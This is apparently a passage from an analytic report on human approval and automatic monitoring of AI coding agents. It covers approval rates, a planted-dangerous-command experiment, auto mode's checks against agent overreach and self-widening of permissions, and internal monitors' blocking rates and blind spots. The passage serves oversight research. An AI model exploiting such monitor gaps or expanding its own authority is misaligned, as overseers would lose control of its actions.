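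Claude's own questions were also mostly about planning. When it stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and it asked more often than people interrupted. These findings could mean that Claude recognises when it is unsure but, as Anthropic acknowledges, they don't show that it stops at the right moments.

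More complex work may get less human involvement. When agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because actions were sometimes classified as involving a human when none was involved.

All these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the agent, and Claude did much of the classifying. Users also chose their own settings, so differences between modes may reflect differences between people or tasks. For example, Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes, but keen users may both submit more changes and adopt auto mode sooner.

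### What a 97% approval rate means

A user who rejects 3% of requests approves 97%. Anthropic suspects that many people click through the prompts by reflex, but such a high rate would also make sense if nearly all the requests were good. In the earlier expected-loss comparison, $s$ was the share of right proposals, and $r$ and $f$ were the chances of accepting a right one and a wrong one. In those terms,

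$$\text{approval rate} = sr + (1-s)f$$

The rarer an agent's wrong proposals are, the less we can learn from the approval rate about whether a reviewer would catch them. Suppose 3% of the proposals are wrong. A reviewer who accepts all the right ones and rejects all the wrong ones has an approval rate of 97%, and so does someone who approves 97% of them without reading any. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, approving every wrong proposal instead of none raises the rate by just 0.1 percentage points.

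The higher rejection rate for plans may mean that users read them more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a command to run the tests.

Measuring $f$ requires proposals that are known to be wrong. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, so $f$ was about 86%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two caught, so the numbers caught by both and by neither can be found by subtraction.

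| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check caught but 5% of those it missed. People apparently tended to miss the same commands as the check, so a human reviewer added little where one would have been most useful.

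The testers weren't approving commands entirely at random. They refused dangerous commands more than four times as often as Claude Code's users refuse ordinary ones, though these are different groups of people. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit would explain this drop, but people who click quickly also reach their 50th prompt sooner, so some of it may come from which testers got that far.

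Real users may be more careful than the testers in the experiment, who had no code of their own to lose and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a practice environment could do much harm. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also meant to be clearly dangerous, so subtler ones might have got past even more people.

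Anthropic used the study to justify a change to its own product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic checks are better than constant approval but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that the outcome would depend less on any reviewer, human or machine.

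Data from real sessions point the same way as the experiment but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so if auto mode produced 2.6 times as many flagged sessions per thousand, perhaps because blocked attempts are also flagged, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. People may also choose manual approval when the work is riskier.

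### Sending only doubtful actions to a person

Auto mode could have been advisory, showing the user a warning whenever the fast filter flagged an action instead of leaving the final decision to the second stage. In Anthropic's tests, the filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, so the user would have seen far fewer prompts than if she had to approve every action.

The filter also flagged about 93% of overreach. If users refused only 13.6% of flagged actions, the rate at which the testers refused dangerous commands, this design would stop about 13% of overreach (0.93 × 0.136). To match the two-stage check, which stops 83%, users would have to refuse about 89% of the dangerous actions that reached them.

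These figures are rough because they combine two different sets of actions. People might also refuse much more often if a prompt were rare and gave a specific reason for concern. Anthropic's experiment is a poor test of this because it mixed unlabelled prompts in with many ordinary ones. Still, an improvement from 14% to 89% is a lot to expect from fewer prompts and a warning label, since testers refused only 17% early in their sessions.

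An advisory design would have a clear advantage because the user knows what she meant by "clean up old branches", while the check has to infer this. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about what the user had agreed to. A short question about her intentions, such as "Should I delete the branches your colleagues use?", might therefore help more than a request to approve a technical command, because it is easier to answer well than "Allow this command?"

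### Who can widen the agent's authority

A user can give the agent more freedom by writing a permission rule or changing modes with a keystroke. A company's administrator can set the default for everyone or turn auto mode off. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let any program run, because they would let the agent bypass the check. Those rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

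The agent shouldn't be able to widen its own authority. By default, auto mode's check has a rule against changes to the agent's own permission settings. The user also can't authorise certain actions within auto mode, such as sending secrets outside the company. She has to take the deliberate step of leaving the mode or running the command herself.

The developer has the widest influence because it sets the default. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, while still recommending that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who had already set their own default kept it. For everyone else, Anthropic now made the decision to hand over control, unless they opted out.

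If Claude Code's users tend to leave control as it was at the start, as Montgomery's students seemed to, many will stay in auto mode because they started there. A year of usage data would then show a large rise in automatic approval, but that rise would not be evidence that users had come to trust the agent more.

Taking control back is simpler, because a user can interrupt Claude Code without its agreement. Being able to interrupt is less useful when the agent works quickly or the user is doing something else. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from researchers on multi-agent systems, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that decisions about transferring control must allow for slow responses and for actions already underway. Interrupting an agent also can't undo an irreversible action it has already taken, such as sending an email to a customer.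 Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface are irreversible.

A log should therefore show more than which actions ran. To reconstruct who was in control, an investigator would need to know

- which mode was active, and who or what had last changed it;
- whether a person, a standing rule or an automatic check had allowed each action;
- what the person saw before approving, and how long she took;
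- which proposals a person or a check had refused.

Without these details, "approved" could mean that someone had studied the command or that a rule from six months ago had allowed it. The model's developer may not have the information either. Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session, but it can't reliably group requests from other companies' agents into sessions, so it may see each action without being able to tell when control passed between the person and the agent.

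### One person and many agents

Approval takes time, which limits how many agents one person can supervise. If each agent asks $q$ questions an hour and a careful answer takes $t$ minutes, the most she can handle is

$$N = \frac{60}{qt}$$

If each agent asks six questions an hour and each answer takes her two minutes, five agents take up all her time. With ten agents, she can give each answer one minute, let half the questions wait, or grant the agents standing permission so that they ask less. Each option makes her consent less informed than before. This already affects ordinary work. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

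At a larger scale, people cannot approve every decision. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (September 2026) that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second. If each decision took a person five seconds to approve, almost 1,900 people would have to be approving decisions at any given moment.

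Anthropic instead uses an automatic monitor that screens every action before it runs. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a separate system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person each week, or one for roughly every 4.5 million decisions.

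People then no longer consent to individual actions. They set the monitors' rules and examine the few cases the monitors rank highest. This can be a sensible use of their time, but they will probably never see what the monitors miss.

The low blocking rate, like the high approval rate, is ambiguous. The agents may almost never attempt anything dangerous, or the monitor may miss most of the dangerous actions they attempt. When Anthropic tested the auto mode check on employees' sessions, the check wrongly blocked one harmless action in 250. The platform's blocking rate of one in 47,000 therefore implies that its monitor is more permissive or that most of the billion decisions were too trivial to raise any doubt.

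Reading a random sample of transcripts wouldn't easily resolve this. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a serious problem that the monitors had missed, a team that read 50 random transcripts a week would expect to find one about every four years. Planting dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor blocks would be much faster. The planted actions would have to resemble what real agents do wrong, which is hard to ensure when real cases are so rare.

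Delegation between agents complicates consent further, because the second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's request would normally be, so everything it does may appear to have the user's permission. Auto mode therefore checks a task when the first agent delegates it, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It checks again when the results come back, in case something the second agent read made it stray from the task.

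### Requirements for human oversight

Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when needed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, since approval prompts make its product slower to use. But its planted-command experiment is evidence that people catch little when approval is routine.

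The case for replacing approval with monitoring is weaker. Anthropic's February report cites the rise in interruptions as support, but that rise may not mean closer supervision. The August experiment compared approval by people with an automatic check and didn't test whether people watching an agent work would have stopped the same commands in time. Mirsky and colleagues add that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it, a problem that applies to monitoring as much as to approval.

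Once Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies, developers will have to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing a system's output and by stopping the system. The article doesn't distinguish between automation that recommends a change of control and automation that makes the change itself. An agent that asks before every step could therefore still fall short if its users approve without understanding what they see, as many of Olson and Sarter's pilots did. An agent that proceeds by itself could also fall short if its users can stop it only after the damage has happened.
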